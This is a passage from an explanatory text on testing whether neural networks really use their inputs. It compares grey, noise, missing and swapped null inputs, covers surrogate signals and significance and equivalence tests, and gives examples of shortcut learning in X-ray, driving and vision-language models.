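Recognising that an X-ray is missing is a different ability from reading one. InternVL3 was much better than Lingshu at declining to grade images that contained no breast, but its density grades for real X-rays were no more accurate than always naming the most common grade. Lingshu graded 49.3% of the real X-rays correctly, about seven percentage points better than that baseline, but it also gave a density grade to four out of five images that contained no breast.

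## Which null input makes a fair comparison?

The mammography test counted grey images, unrelated photographs and missing X-rays together. But a model can react to them very differently, so the choice of null input can change the test's conclusion. In the driving study by de Curtò and colleagues, SmolVLM, a small vision-language model, chose the same action for a grey rectangle as for the real camera frame 90.3% of the time. With no image, it chose the same action as for the real frame only 9.7% of the time. The grey-rectangle result suggests that the model ignores its camera, but the result with no image suggests the opposite.

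Both results fit a model that needs an image in the prompt but makes little use of what the image shows. With the standard prompt, SmolVLM gave the same action in 89% of calls, so a grey image that triggers this action will nearly always match the answer to the real image. The grey image is the fairer test because it removes the picture's content but keeps the prompt's format. The conclusion that SmolVLM makes little use of the image's content holds only for the standard prompt. With a shorter prompt, the grey image changed 53% of its answers instead of 11%.

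### What each replacement isolates

Four larger models in the same study show how much the replacements differ. For five of the study's eight image conditions, the table gives how often each model repeated the action it had chosen for the true frame, over 144 frames:

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Cosmos3 | MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frame again | 97.9% | 87.5% | 100% | 20.8% |
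| Grey | 39.6% | 22.2% | 0% | 22.9% |
| Random colours | 39.6% | 9.0% | 0% | 18.8% |
| No image | 39.6% | 22.2% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Frame from another scenario | 33.3% | 47.9% | 98.6% | 20.8% |

Replacing MiniCPM's camera frame with a picture of entirely different traffic changed only 1.4% of its answers, while grey, noise and a missing image each changed every answer. The model answered "slow" to 142 of the 144 real frames and "stop" whenever the input showed no road. Its answers therefore depend on whether a road is visible, but hardly on which road it is. A test that used only grey, noise or a missing image would have missed this and made MiniCPM look like the model that depends most on its camera.

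Qwen answered "stop" to all 432 grey, random and missing images. It also answered "stop" to 57 of the 144 real frames, which accounts for its 39.6% agreement. In those 57 frames, the car ahead was typically 5 metres away, so stopping was sensible. The agreement is therefore not a sign that Qwen ignored the image in those frames, because its cautious default happened to match a sensible answer.

Question-answering models show similar differences. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine models a black picture, Gaussian noise or an unrelated photograph, and counted how often they invented an answer. For the unrelated photograph, that meant asserting that it contained objects that only the question had mentioned. Five of the models are enough to show the pattern:

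| Model | Black | Noise | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% | 15.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 37.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% | 54.2% |

The two Qwen2.5 models do about equally badly on black pictures, but on noise the smaller one invents answers seven times as often as the larger one. LLaVA-NeXT does much better than the large Qwen2.5 model on black pictures and much worse on unrelated photographs. A ranking of these models by "visual grounding" would therefore depend on which null input the tester chose.

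### Subtracting the noise floor

Kimi-K3 is the model that rarely gave the same answer twice. De Curtò and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the noise floor:

adjusted dependence = share of answers that differ on grey − share that differ on the identical frame

For Kimi-K3, this is 0.771 − 0.792 = −0.021, or about zero.

The correction can miss a change in how a model answers. Suppose a model chooses "slow" or "stop" at random, with equal probability, for every real frame and always answers "stop" to a grey one. Its repeated answers to the same real frame differ half the time, and its real-frame and grey-frame answers also differ half the time. Its adjusted dependence is therefore zero, even though its answers are random for real frames and fixed for grey ones. Comparing how often each action occurs under each condition would detect this change. De Curtò and colleagues made such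 a comparison with a chi-squared test, and for Kimi-K3 they found a difference that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 times.

They nevertheless classify Kimi-K3 as random with respect to the image, which is a little too strong. When they ran the whole set of tests twice, half an hour apart, the adjusted dependence was +0.160 and then −0.021. If the answers were purely random, a value of 0.160 from 144 frames would be more than three standard errors from zero. The type of image probably shifted the mix of actions, but the answer to any particular frame was too unstable to steer by. Their rule of thumb, which treats dependence as inconclusive unless it exceeds 1.5 times the noise floor, leads to the same practical conclusion in both runs.

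### Refusals and unreadable answers

A program usually has to extract the action from the model's text, and it sometimes fails. For one model in the driving study, it could not read 54 of the 144 answers to grey images, compared with 1 of the 144 answers to real frames. If unreadable answers count as a separate action, the association between image and action is 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), and highly significant. Among the readable answers, the association is exactly zero, so the grey image made the model refuse or break the format but did not change its decisions.

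Whether declining to answer when the image is blank counts as using the image depends on the question. In the mammography test, declining was the correct response to a missing X-ray, and a model that declines has evidently detected some difference in the input. But a driving model could detect a blank image without using the road to steer, so a tester should report refusals and changed decisions separately.

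Some answers are missing only because the model reached its limit on tokens (pieces of words) before giving an action. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, two models that write out their reasoning before choosing an action lost 64% and 60% of their answers this way. With a limit of 4,096 and a stricter output format, the losses fell to 28% and 0.7%. If a strange image makes a model reason for longer, a tight limit alone can make the model appear to depend on the image.

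Refusals can also distort results in the other direction. Earlier versions of Hong and Quan's study reported that in 75.9% of cases a model had registered the black picture, shifted its predictions and still invented an answer. Hong and Quan had counted a response as invented if the model assigned it a higher probability than a fixed refusal sentence. A model nearly always assigns a higher probability to its own wording, even when both responses are refusals, so the test labelled 6,827 of 6,828 cases as inventions. After they switched to judging the responses themselves, the 75.9% figure dropped to 28.1%. For Qwen3-VL-32B, it dropped from 98.9% to 0.9%.

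### A blank is also a signal

A black square contains no information about a particular photograph, but a network still processes it, and it may resemble something the network recognizes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small patches of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. With half of each picture blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A flatworm, for example, was classified as a crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares resembles. Even with only a quarter of the picture blacked out, most wrong predictions had little to do with what was still visible. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

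These pictures were partly degraded, not null, but the bias affects any test that replaces one region. If the lungs in an X-ray were blacked out, the score would fall because of the black patch as well as the missing lungs. The fill colour also matters. Jain and colleagues used eight different colours to work out which regions mattered to ResNet-50, and the results for different colours agreed barely more than random picks would.

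Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they divide a picture into patches and process these as a set, so an experimenter can delete patches without replacing them. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested kept its original prediction in many cases, and when the prediction changed, it was usually to a related class. But deletion isn't always neutral. Removing the image affected SmolVLM far more than replacing it with a grey one, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that built-in support for missing values can make the bias worse, as it did for a decision-tree program on two medical datasets.

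### Pregnant men

Mismatched inputs avoid strange-looking pictures, but they combine values that don't belong together. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical table with columns for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, so the model has to make predictions for patients unlike any in its training data.

A simulation with a known right answer shows the effect. The output was a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had a weight of 1. Two of these five were strongly correlated. After shuffling, random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Ordinary linear regression got the order right on the same data. The error therefore came from flexible models extrapolating to feature combinations that never occurred, not from shuffling alone.

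In another simulation, only the first of two correlated features affected the output, yet shuffling the second changed a random forest's predictions. The forest did respond to the irrelevant feature, but mostly for combinations outside its training data. A null-input test with a side input has the same problem. If a chest X-ray is paired with notes about a broken wrist, a change in the output may reflect the conflict between the image and the notes.

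*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacements that respect the relations between features. For example, a tester could swap X-rays only between patients with similar notes. This avoids impossible combinations of X-ray and notes, but the test then measures only what the X-ray adds to the notes. If the notes determine the diagnosis, the replacement X-ray will show the same disease, and the score may not fall even for a network that relies entirely on the X-ray.

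### Retraining on the altered inputs

Another remedy is to train new networks on the altered inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour. (Giles Hooker, who co-wrote the permutation paper, is a different person.) ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New copies trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%.

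After retraining, only about 13 points of the original 76-point drop remained. The other 63 came from the network's reaction to pictures unlike those it had trained on, so the original drop was a badly misleading measure of how much information the pixels carried. Retraining also reduced the missingness bias in Jain and colleagues' experiments, where a ResNet trained with half the patches missing changed its predictions much less often when patches were removed.

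However, retraining produces a different network, and its score doesn't measure how much the original network relied on the removed input. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on the hospital's printed label. The tester covers the label in all the pictures and retrains, and the new classifier learns to use the lungs and scores just as well. This shows that the task can be done without the label, but the original classifier, which the hospital has installed, may still depend on it completely. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant inputs.

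When the whole input is null, retraining amounts to the noise/noise run, which has the same limitation.

### From matched noise to real recordings

A tester who cannot retrain can at least make the null input less strange. The simplest step is to copy the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the real data:

null value = μ + σ × a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

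This prevents the kind of failure that mean-shifted noise caused in the weather model. Shuffling a recording's values goes further, since it keeps every original value. But both methods destroy the relation between neighbouring values.

Phase randomisation, also called phase scrambling, preserves much of that relation. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, used it to check whether irregular signals, including brain waves, had any structure beyond simple correlations over time. A Fourier transform gives the wave at each frequency f a strength A(f) and a phase, which says where its peaks fall. The tester adds a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees to each phase, leaves A(f) unchanged and transforms back. (Negative frequencies get the opposite angle, so that the result contains only real numbers.)

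Randomisation leaves the power spectrum, which lists the squared strengths A(f)², unchanged. The spectrum determines how similar values are at any distance in time, so the new signal is as smooth or as rough as the old one. But the timing of events is lost. For example, a single click of height 1 in a recording of 1,000 samples consists of waves whose peaks coincide at one moment. After randomisation, the peaks no longer coincide, and the click becomes a faint hiss over the whole recording, with a typical height of 1/√1000, or about 0.03.

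Randomising the phases also loses the real distribution of values, because adding many waves with random phases tends to produce a bell curve. Theiler and colleagues therefore describe an amplitude-adjusted version, which rescales the recording to a bell curve, randomises the phases, and then puts the original values back in the rank order of the result. *Unified functional network and nonlinear time series analysis for complex systems science* (2015) notes that this leaves the spectrum only approximately right. Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, reduce the error by correcting the spectrum and the values in turn until neither changes.

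| Null input | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise with matched mean and variance | Average and spread | Distribution of values, all correlation over time |
| Shuffled values | Every value | All correlation over time |
| Phase-randomised signal | Mean, variance and power spectrum | Timing of events, distribution of values |
| Amplitude-adjusted signal | Every value, approximate power spectrum | Timing of events |
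| Real input from another item | Everything a single real input contains | The link with this item's answer |

Two mistakes can make phase-randomised signals look artificial. The Fourier transform treats a recording as a loop, so a large difference between the first and last values creates a jump where they meet. Randomisation spreads this jump over the whole recording as high-frequency noise, which a network might react to. Schreiber and Schmitz recommend cutting the recording so that its ends match. With several channels, as in EEG, the tester should also add the same random phase shift to every channel at a given frequency. Otherwise, neighbouring electrodes, which normally record similar signals, will appear unrelated.

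A more serious mistake is to copy statistics from the real input that reveal the answer. Randomising the phases within each word's piece of signal would barely change the frequency-band strengths that the EEG-to-text decoders receive, so a decoder would score almost as well as it does on the real input. The spectrum should come from another item or from an average over the training data. So should the mean and variance if they also help reveal the answer, for example because ill patients' X-rays are generally brighter.

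A real input from another item is the closest match, and testers can control how much it shares with the original. Swapping X-rays between patients at the same hospital changes the lungs but keeps the printed label, while swapping between hospitals changes both. A classifier that reads only the label will fail only the second test. But a mismatched input can mislead the model because it supports an answer of its own, as the mismatched pictures seem to have done in the word-rating experiment.

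### Testing the difference

Swapping real inputs also leads directly to a significance test. In a permutation test, the tester reassigns the inputs to the items at random, scores the network again, and repeats this B times. If k of the reassignments score at least as well as the true pairing, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Schreiber and Schmitz calculate that a test needs at least 19 random versions to reach significance at the 5% level, or 39 if it counts differences in either direction. De Curtò and colleagues used 5,000 shuffles. For Qwen and Cosmos3, the relation between the chosen action and the distance to the car ahead had a p-value of 0.0002, the smallest possible with that many.

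The shuffling has to keep related items together, such as several readings of one sentence or successive frames from the same drive, because shuffling them individually underestimates how large an effect chance can produce. Testing several null inputs also makes a false alarm more likely. With seven independent comparisons at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 30%, so de Curtò and colleagues apply a correction that requires smaller p-values.

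The X-ray network that scored 71% shows how much depends on the null input. It also happens to output "healthy" for 71% of all patients, so if the tester shuffles the X-rays between patients, its expected accuracy is

0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.29 = 58.4%

with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for 1,000 patients. The real score is more than nine standard deviations higher, so the network certainly uses the X-rays. Now suppose that it answers "healthy" to every grey image. The null score is then 70%, and the difference shrinks to one point.

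To put an interval around that difference, the tester compares the two runs item by item. With b items right only on the real input, c right only on the null input and n items altogether,

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

Here b is 150 (ill patients the network classified correctly) and c is 140 (healthy patients it classified as ill). The difference is 1 point with a standard error of 1.7, which gives a 95% interval from −2.3 to +4.3 points, so it is not significant. The two tests don't contradict each other. The shuffled X-rays show that the network's output depends on the picture, and the grey ones show that it is still barely more accurate than always predicting "healthy".

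### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

An interval from −2.3 to +4.3 is compatible with both no benefit and a useful one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reporting such results as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. A small enough test will find no significant difference between any two scores, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out for language models.

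To support a claim of no difference, a tester has to show that any difference is smaller than some margin m. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests. One test has to reject a true difference of −m or lower, and the other has to reject a true difference of +m or higher. At the 5% level, both tests reject if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. For the X-rays, that interval runs from −1.8 to +3.8 points, which establishes equivalence within 5 points but not within 3.

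The tester should choose the margin before seeing the results, because it can decide the outcome. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors, one difference had a 90% interval from −2.0 to +6.2 points, which passes with a margin of 10 but fails with a margin of 5. In medicine, researchers can base the margin on what change patients say they notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. Nobody has set such a standard for null-input tests, and a fixed one would not suit every task. Five points may be little for an X-ray classifier, but the MEG decoder trained on Sherlock Holmes beat noise by only twice that.

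*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin that the data support, which is 3.8 points for the X-rays. The method also helps with very large tests, where even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The EEG-to-text decoder results have no error bars, so readers cannot work out this margin for them.

Narrow margins require many patients. If the real and null runs disagree about as often as in the X-ray example and the true difference is zero, a tester needs about 1,000 patients for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points, and about 25,000 for equivalence within 1 point. Even then, equivalent scores wouldn't mean that the network gave the same answers in both runs. The X-ray network gave a different answer to the grey image for 290 of the 1,000 patients, but its gains and losses almost cancelled out.

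## What does it prove when the output does change?

If the score falls to chance on a fair null input, and the drop is far larger than luck could explain, the network must depend on something in the input, but the test can't show what. The X-ray classifier in the worked example, for instance, might be using either the lungs or the hospital's printed label.

### An answer hidden in a combination

People who build datasets often make a similar inference. They train a network, called a partial-input baseline, on only part of each item, such as the hypothesis without its premise. If it does badly, they tend to conclude that the dataset has no shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two versions of SNLI to show why this doesn't follow.

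In the first version, every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier gets the same sentence with three different labels, so it can't beat 33% accuracy. A network that also receives the premise only has to copy it to answer correctly.

A premise-only baseline would expose that trick at once, so the second version hides the label from both baselines. Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F). Together the two words determine the label:

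| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Implied | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Implied | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Implied |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, one code word leaves all three labels equally likely, while both together leave no doubt. With X for the premise, Z for the hypothesis and Y for the label, the remaining uncertainty is

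H(Y | X) = H(Y | Z) = log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits

H(Y | X, Z) = 0 bits

In a null-input test, a network that has memorised this table scores 100% with the real premises and has an expected score of 33% when noise replaces the premise. A premise from another item also gives 33%, because its code word fits the label only one time in three. The network depends on both inputs as heavily as possible, yet it has learned nothing about what the sentences mean.

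The ordinary SNLI has milder shortcuts of this kind. When Feng and colleagues also gave a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a net correction of 15% of its errors. The same type of classifier scored 88.3% with the whole premise. In one item, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the extra word was "camera". The classifier correctly switched to "contradiction", presumably because people who face a camera in photo captions are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues treat the extra word as useless to a human reader, which is a little too strict, since a premise that ends in "beach" is fair evidence that somebody is outdoors.

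### Removing the object instead of the picture

Vision-language models similarly depend more on having the picture than on having the right part of it. In *Seeing without Looking*, seven models answered yes/no questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. They scored 94–98% with the photograph and 50–57% without it, so by a null-input test they depended on it almost completely. But they still scored 76–81% when the experimenters blacked out three quarters of the picture.

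The experimenters then took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and altered only the object. They blacked out its exact shape, blacked out a whole rectangle around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the share of "yes" answers:

| Model | Object intact | Shape black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
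| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Answering "yes" can be reasonable in the two middle columns. A black patch in the exact shape of a baseball glove, at the end of a player's arm, is still good evidence of a glove. A black rectangle hides the place where the glove would be, so "yes" may be a sensible guess. In the last column, the generator has replaced the glove with something else, so the right answer is "no" unless the picture contains another glove. Every model still answered "yes" at least a quarter of the time, probably because the rest of the scene suggested the object.

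Counting only final answers also hides part of the response. The study measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" with

margin = ln p(yes) − ln p(no)

A fall in the margin from 4 to 1 lowers the probability of "yes" from 98% to 73% without changing the answer. The margins fell after each alteration, so the models had responded to the change, but the margins mostly stayed well above their level with no picture.

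A steep fall in accuracy can accompany better judgement. When the experimenters mixed the pictures with 75% noise, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B had the lowest accuracy, at 54% and 60%. In a separate run that also offered the answer "unknown", those two chose it for 78% and 81% of the noisy pictures. LLaVA was 72% accurate under the same noise but never chose "unknown" when it was offered.

### Blurring a picture in stages

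In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, the experimenters blurred each picture in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were unrecognisable, and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, 32.2% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B were unchanged, as were 28.7% from the 7B version and 48.1% from LLaVA-v1.6. A model that guessed "yes" or "no" independently at each step would keep its answer through all seven only 0.8% of the time (½ to the seventh power).

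That calculation doesn't allow for a model that defaults to one answer when the picture is too blurred to use. On RePOPE, a relabelled edition of POPE, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. This could mean that the model answered many questions correctly without using the picture, but the figures also roughly fit a model that relies on the picture and has a default answer. If such a model is right about 93% of clear pictures and always answers "no" to blurred ones, and "no" is correct half the time, its accuracy under blur is 50% and about half of its answers never change. About 93% of those unchanged answers are correct because the model gave the same answers when the pictures were clear.

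The study itself cautions that an unchanged answer can be justified if enough evidence survives the blur. A blurred beach still looks like a beach. By the last step, though, not much useful evidence can have been left, as the accuracy over all 42,078 questions shows:

| Model | Clear | Without colour | Strongest blur | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0% | 61.1% | 37.2% | 34.8% |
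| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1% | 63.7% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 54.7% | 51.8% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

The models did about as well with the most blurred pictures as with no picture. They scored 20 to 30 points lower without the picture, so they depend on it.

The same study shows how crude that dependence can be. It used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit had changed the correct count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct count for 138 of the original pictures and 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the original number after the edit. With the ostrich, the model apparently used the picture to recognise the bird and then gave the usual number of legs for one. A null-input test can't distinguish this shortcut from counting, because removing the picture also removes the ostrich.

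The network's internal state often contained information about the third leg. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar number (62.5% for the 7B version), a small classifier trained on one of its middle layers assigned the true count a probability above one half. The experimenters also copied the model's internal state from its run on the edited picture into its run on the original. This shifted the answer towards the new count only when they copied the state in the later layers. So the information was available but had little effect on the answer, as with the driving model that detected an obstacle and hit it.

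### X-ray markers and blank corners

Real datasets can contain cues like the printed label in the X-ray example. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues at the University of Washington examined networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. According to the university's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), they were worried about datasets in which all the ill patients come from one collection and all the others from another. A network can then succeed by recognising the collection.

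They trained networks as the published papers had. The networks did well on new images from the same collections, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image and the patient's diaphragm, as well as or instead of the lungs. Such maps can mislead, but the failure at other hospitals is independent evidence. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones, and they point to differences between X-ray machines and in patient positioning. All these networks used the X-ray, so a null-input test would not have revealed the problem.

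Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Dhar and Shamir, in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets* (2021), trained and tested networks on parts of images that had no relevant content. For several datasets they used a 20-by-20-pixel square from the apparently blank background. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) reports that, on a set of portraits called Yale Faces B, these networks classified 87.8% of the images correctly from the squares alone, compared with 3.6% for guessing. On Kvasir, a set of endoscopy pictures, they classified 30.8% correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

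Like the results from the hypothesis-only classifiers, this is evidence about the dataset, not about networks trained on whole portraits. The X-ray researchers, however, did test networks trained on whole images.

In a newer study, *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) apply the method to thirteen cancer datasets and report accuracies of up to 93% from small squares. They compare this with a chance level of 50%, which is probably far too low. On the skin cancer set DermaMNIST, four different networks all scored 93.42% on squares from all four corners. Different networks are very unlikely to make the same number of errors every time unless they all give the same answer to every image. In that case, 93.42% is just the share of images in the more common class.

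BreakHis, a set of breast tissue slides, gives better evidence. Accuracy on the squares reached up to 88%, while always choosing the more common class would give a little under 70%. But the squares may contain tissue whose colour is medically relevant. The slides also come from only 82 patients, and if images of the same patient were in both the training and test sets, the network could have recognised the patient by the stain.

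### Pictures drawn from brain activity

A decoder can also use the right signal but get less from it than its output suggests. Some systems use fMRI recordings to reconstruct what a person is looking at. A translator converts the recording into a list of numbers that describes the picture, and a pretrained image generator draws a picture from those numbers. The results on a large collection called the Natural Scenes Dataset are very realistic.

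Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, ran two of these systems on another dataset, whose test pictures belonged to categories absent from training. The output still looked realistic but matched the true pictures much less closely. Even when the true picture was a simple geometric shape, the systems produced a realistic image. An older method worked on both datasets, so the recordings did contain usable information about the new pictures.

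The reason lies partly in the translator, which uses linear regression. For any recording, its output is

description = m₁ y₁ + m₂ y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where yᵢ is the description of the i-th training picture and mᵢ is a weight that depends on the recording. The result is always a mixture of training descriptions. In the Natural Scenes Dataset these form only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the test pictures come from the same groups. When Shirakawa and colleagues left one group out of the training, the translator often assigned none of that group's pictures to the right group, where guessing would get one in forty.

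A widely used score largely failed to reveal this problem. It measures how often the predicted description is closer to the true picture than to another random test picture, and it often stayed above the 50% expected from guessing. For example, if the translator turns a skiing picture into something like surfing, the prediction still counts as correct when the other picture shows a giraffe.

The researchers also tried a null input, made by shuffling each brain location's values across the test pictures. They then generated five images for each picture and kept the one most similar to the true picture, as one of the original studies had done. This still produced convincing examples. If one image in ten resembles the target by luck, at least one of five will do so 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), so a null run needs the same selection step as the real one.

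The decoders did depend on brain activity. The translator identified a picture's group much better when the training had included that group. Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the translator mainly selects a category from its training, and that the rest of the image comes from the generator. Substituting the recording for a random other picture would therefore usually lower the score, because the category would be wrong. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, proposes adding a null from within the same category, such as the recording for a different giraffe. If the score then stays the same, the decoder has recovered only the category. Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated the measure on independent data.

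### Narrowing down the cause

Counterfactual inputs can separate the effect of the lungs from the effect of the label if the tester edits one at a time. Adding signs of pneumonia to healthy lungs should change the diagnosis, but changing the label should not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses the second kind of edit to test AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's work. The experimenters move a cue and leave the error where it was, so only the cue can explain a new answer. They also measure accuracy, because a judge can depend on a cue even if its answer doesn't follow the cue to its new place.

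Such edits only test cues that somebody has thought of. The tester must also be sure what the correct answer is after the edit, and uncertainty about this was a weakness of the protein experiments. An edited picture may also contain traces of the editing, and the network could respond to those instead.

Testers can also remove only the relevant region. If a classifier still recognises pneumonia after the lungs are covered, it must be using something else, perhaps including the outline of the cover. A fall in the score is harder to interpret, because missingness bias may have caused part of it. The method also requires a clear boundary between relevant and irrelevant parts, which a photograph may lack. A kitchen, for example, is legitimate evidence for a kettle. For pictures with no blank background to test separately, Erukude and colleagues propose applying filters to the whole image, because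 these affect the visible content and the hidden background signal differently.

Testing on data from a new source can expose shortcuts that nobody suspected, as it did for the COVID-19 networks, but not shortcuts that both sources share. If every hospital uses portable machines for its sickest patients, a network that recognises portable machines will do well at all of them.

A change in the score at a new hospital may also have an innocent cause. Suppose that a network recognises 80% of healthy patients and 95% of ill ones. Where 70% of patients are healthy, its accuracy is

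0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 84.5%

and where 30% are healthy, it is 90.5%. Neither the network nor the images of either group have changed. The tester should therefore compare the two rates separately.

### Small and realistic disturbances

A null-input test includes no slightly disturbed inputs, so it can't show how a network handles them.

Two X-ray classifiers might both score 90% on real images and 70% on noise, even if one bases its output on the lungs and the other on average brightness. Brightness could predict illness if the ward with the most ill patients has a machine that produces brighter images. If a technician then adjusts that machine, the second classifier may start to label ill patients as healthy, while the first works as before. This danger is realistic, since Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found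 that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can serve as shortcuts for COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

A model can depend strongly on its input and still be fragile. Feng and colleagues point to earlier findings that simple paraphrases cause errors in systems that judge whether one sentence implies another, and that common typing errors badly damage machine translation. A translation program depends on the text it translates and would fail completely on random letters, but that failure doesn't show how it will handle "teh" instead of "the".

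Adding a little random noise to real inputs is a better test, but it covers only random errors, as the hurricane forecasts showed. Suppose that the brightness classifier adds up 784 pixels, each with the same weight w, and that every pixel changes by an amount ε. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the typical change in the total is

√784 × w × ε = 28 w ε

If every pixel brightens by ε, the change is 784 w ε, which is 28 times as large. The classifier could therefore pass a test with random noise but fail after an adjustment to the machine, even if the adjustment changed each pixel by no more than the noise did.
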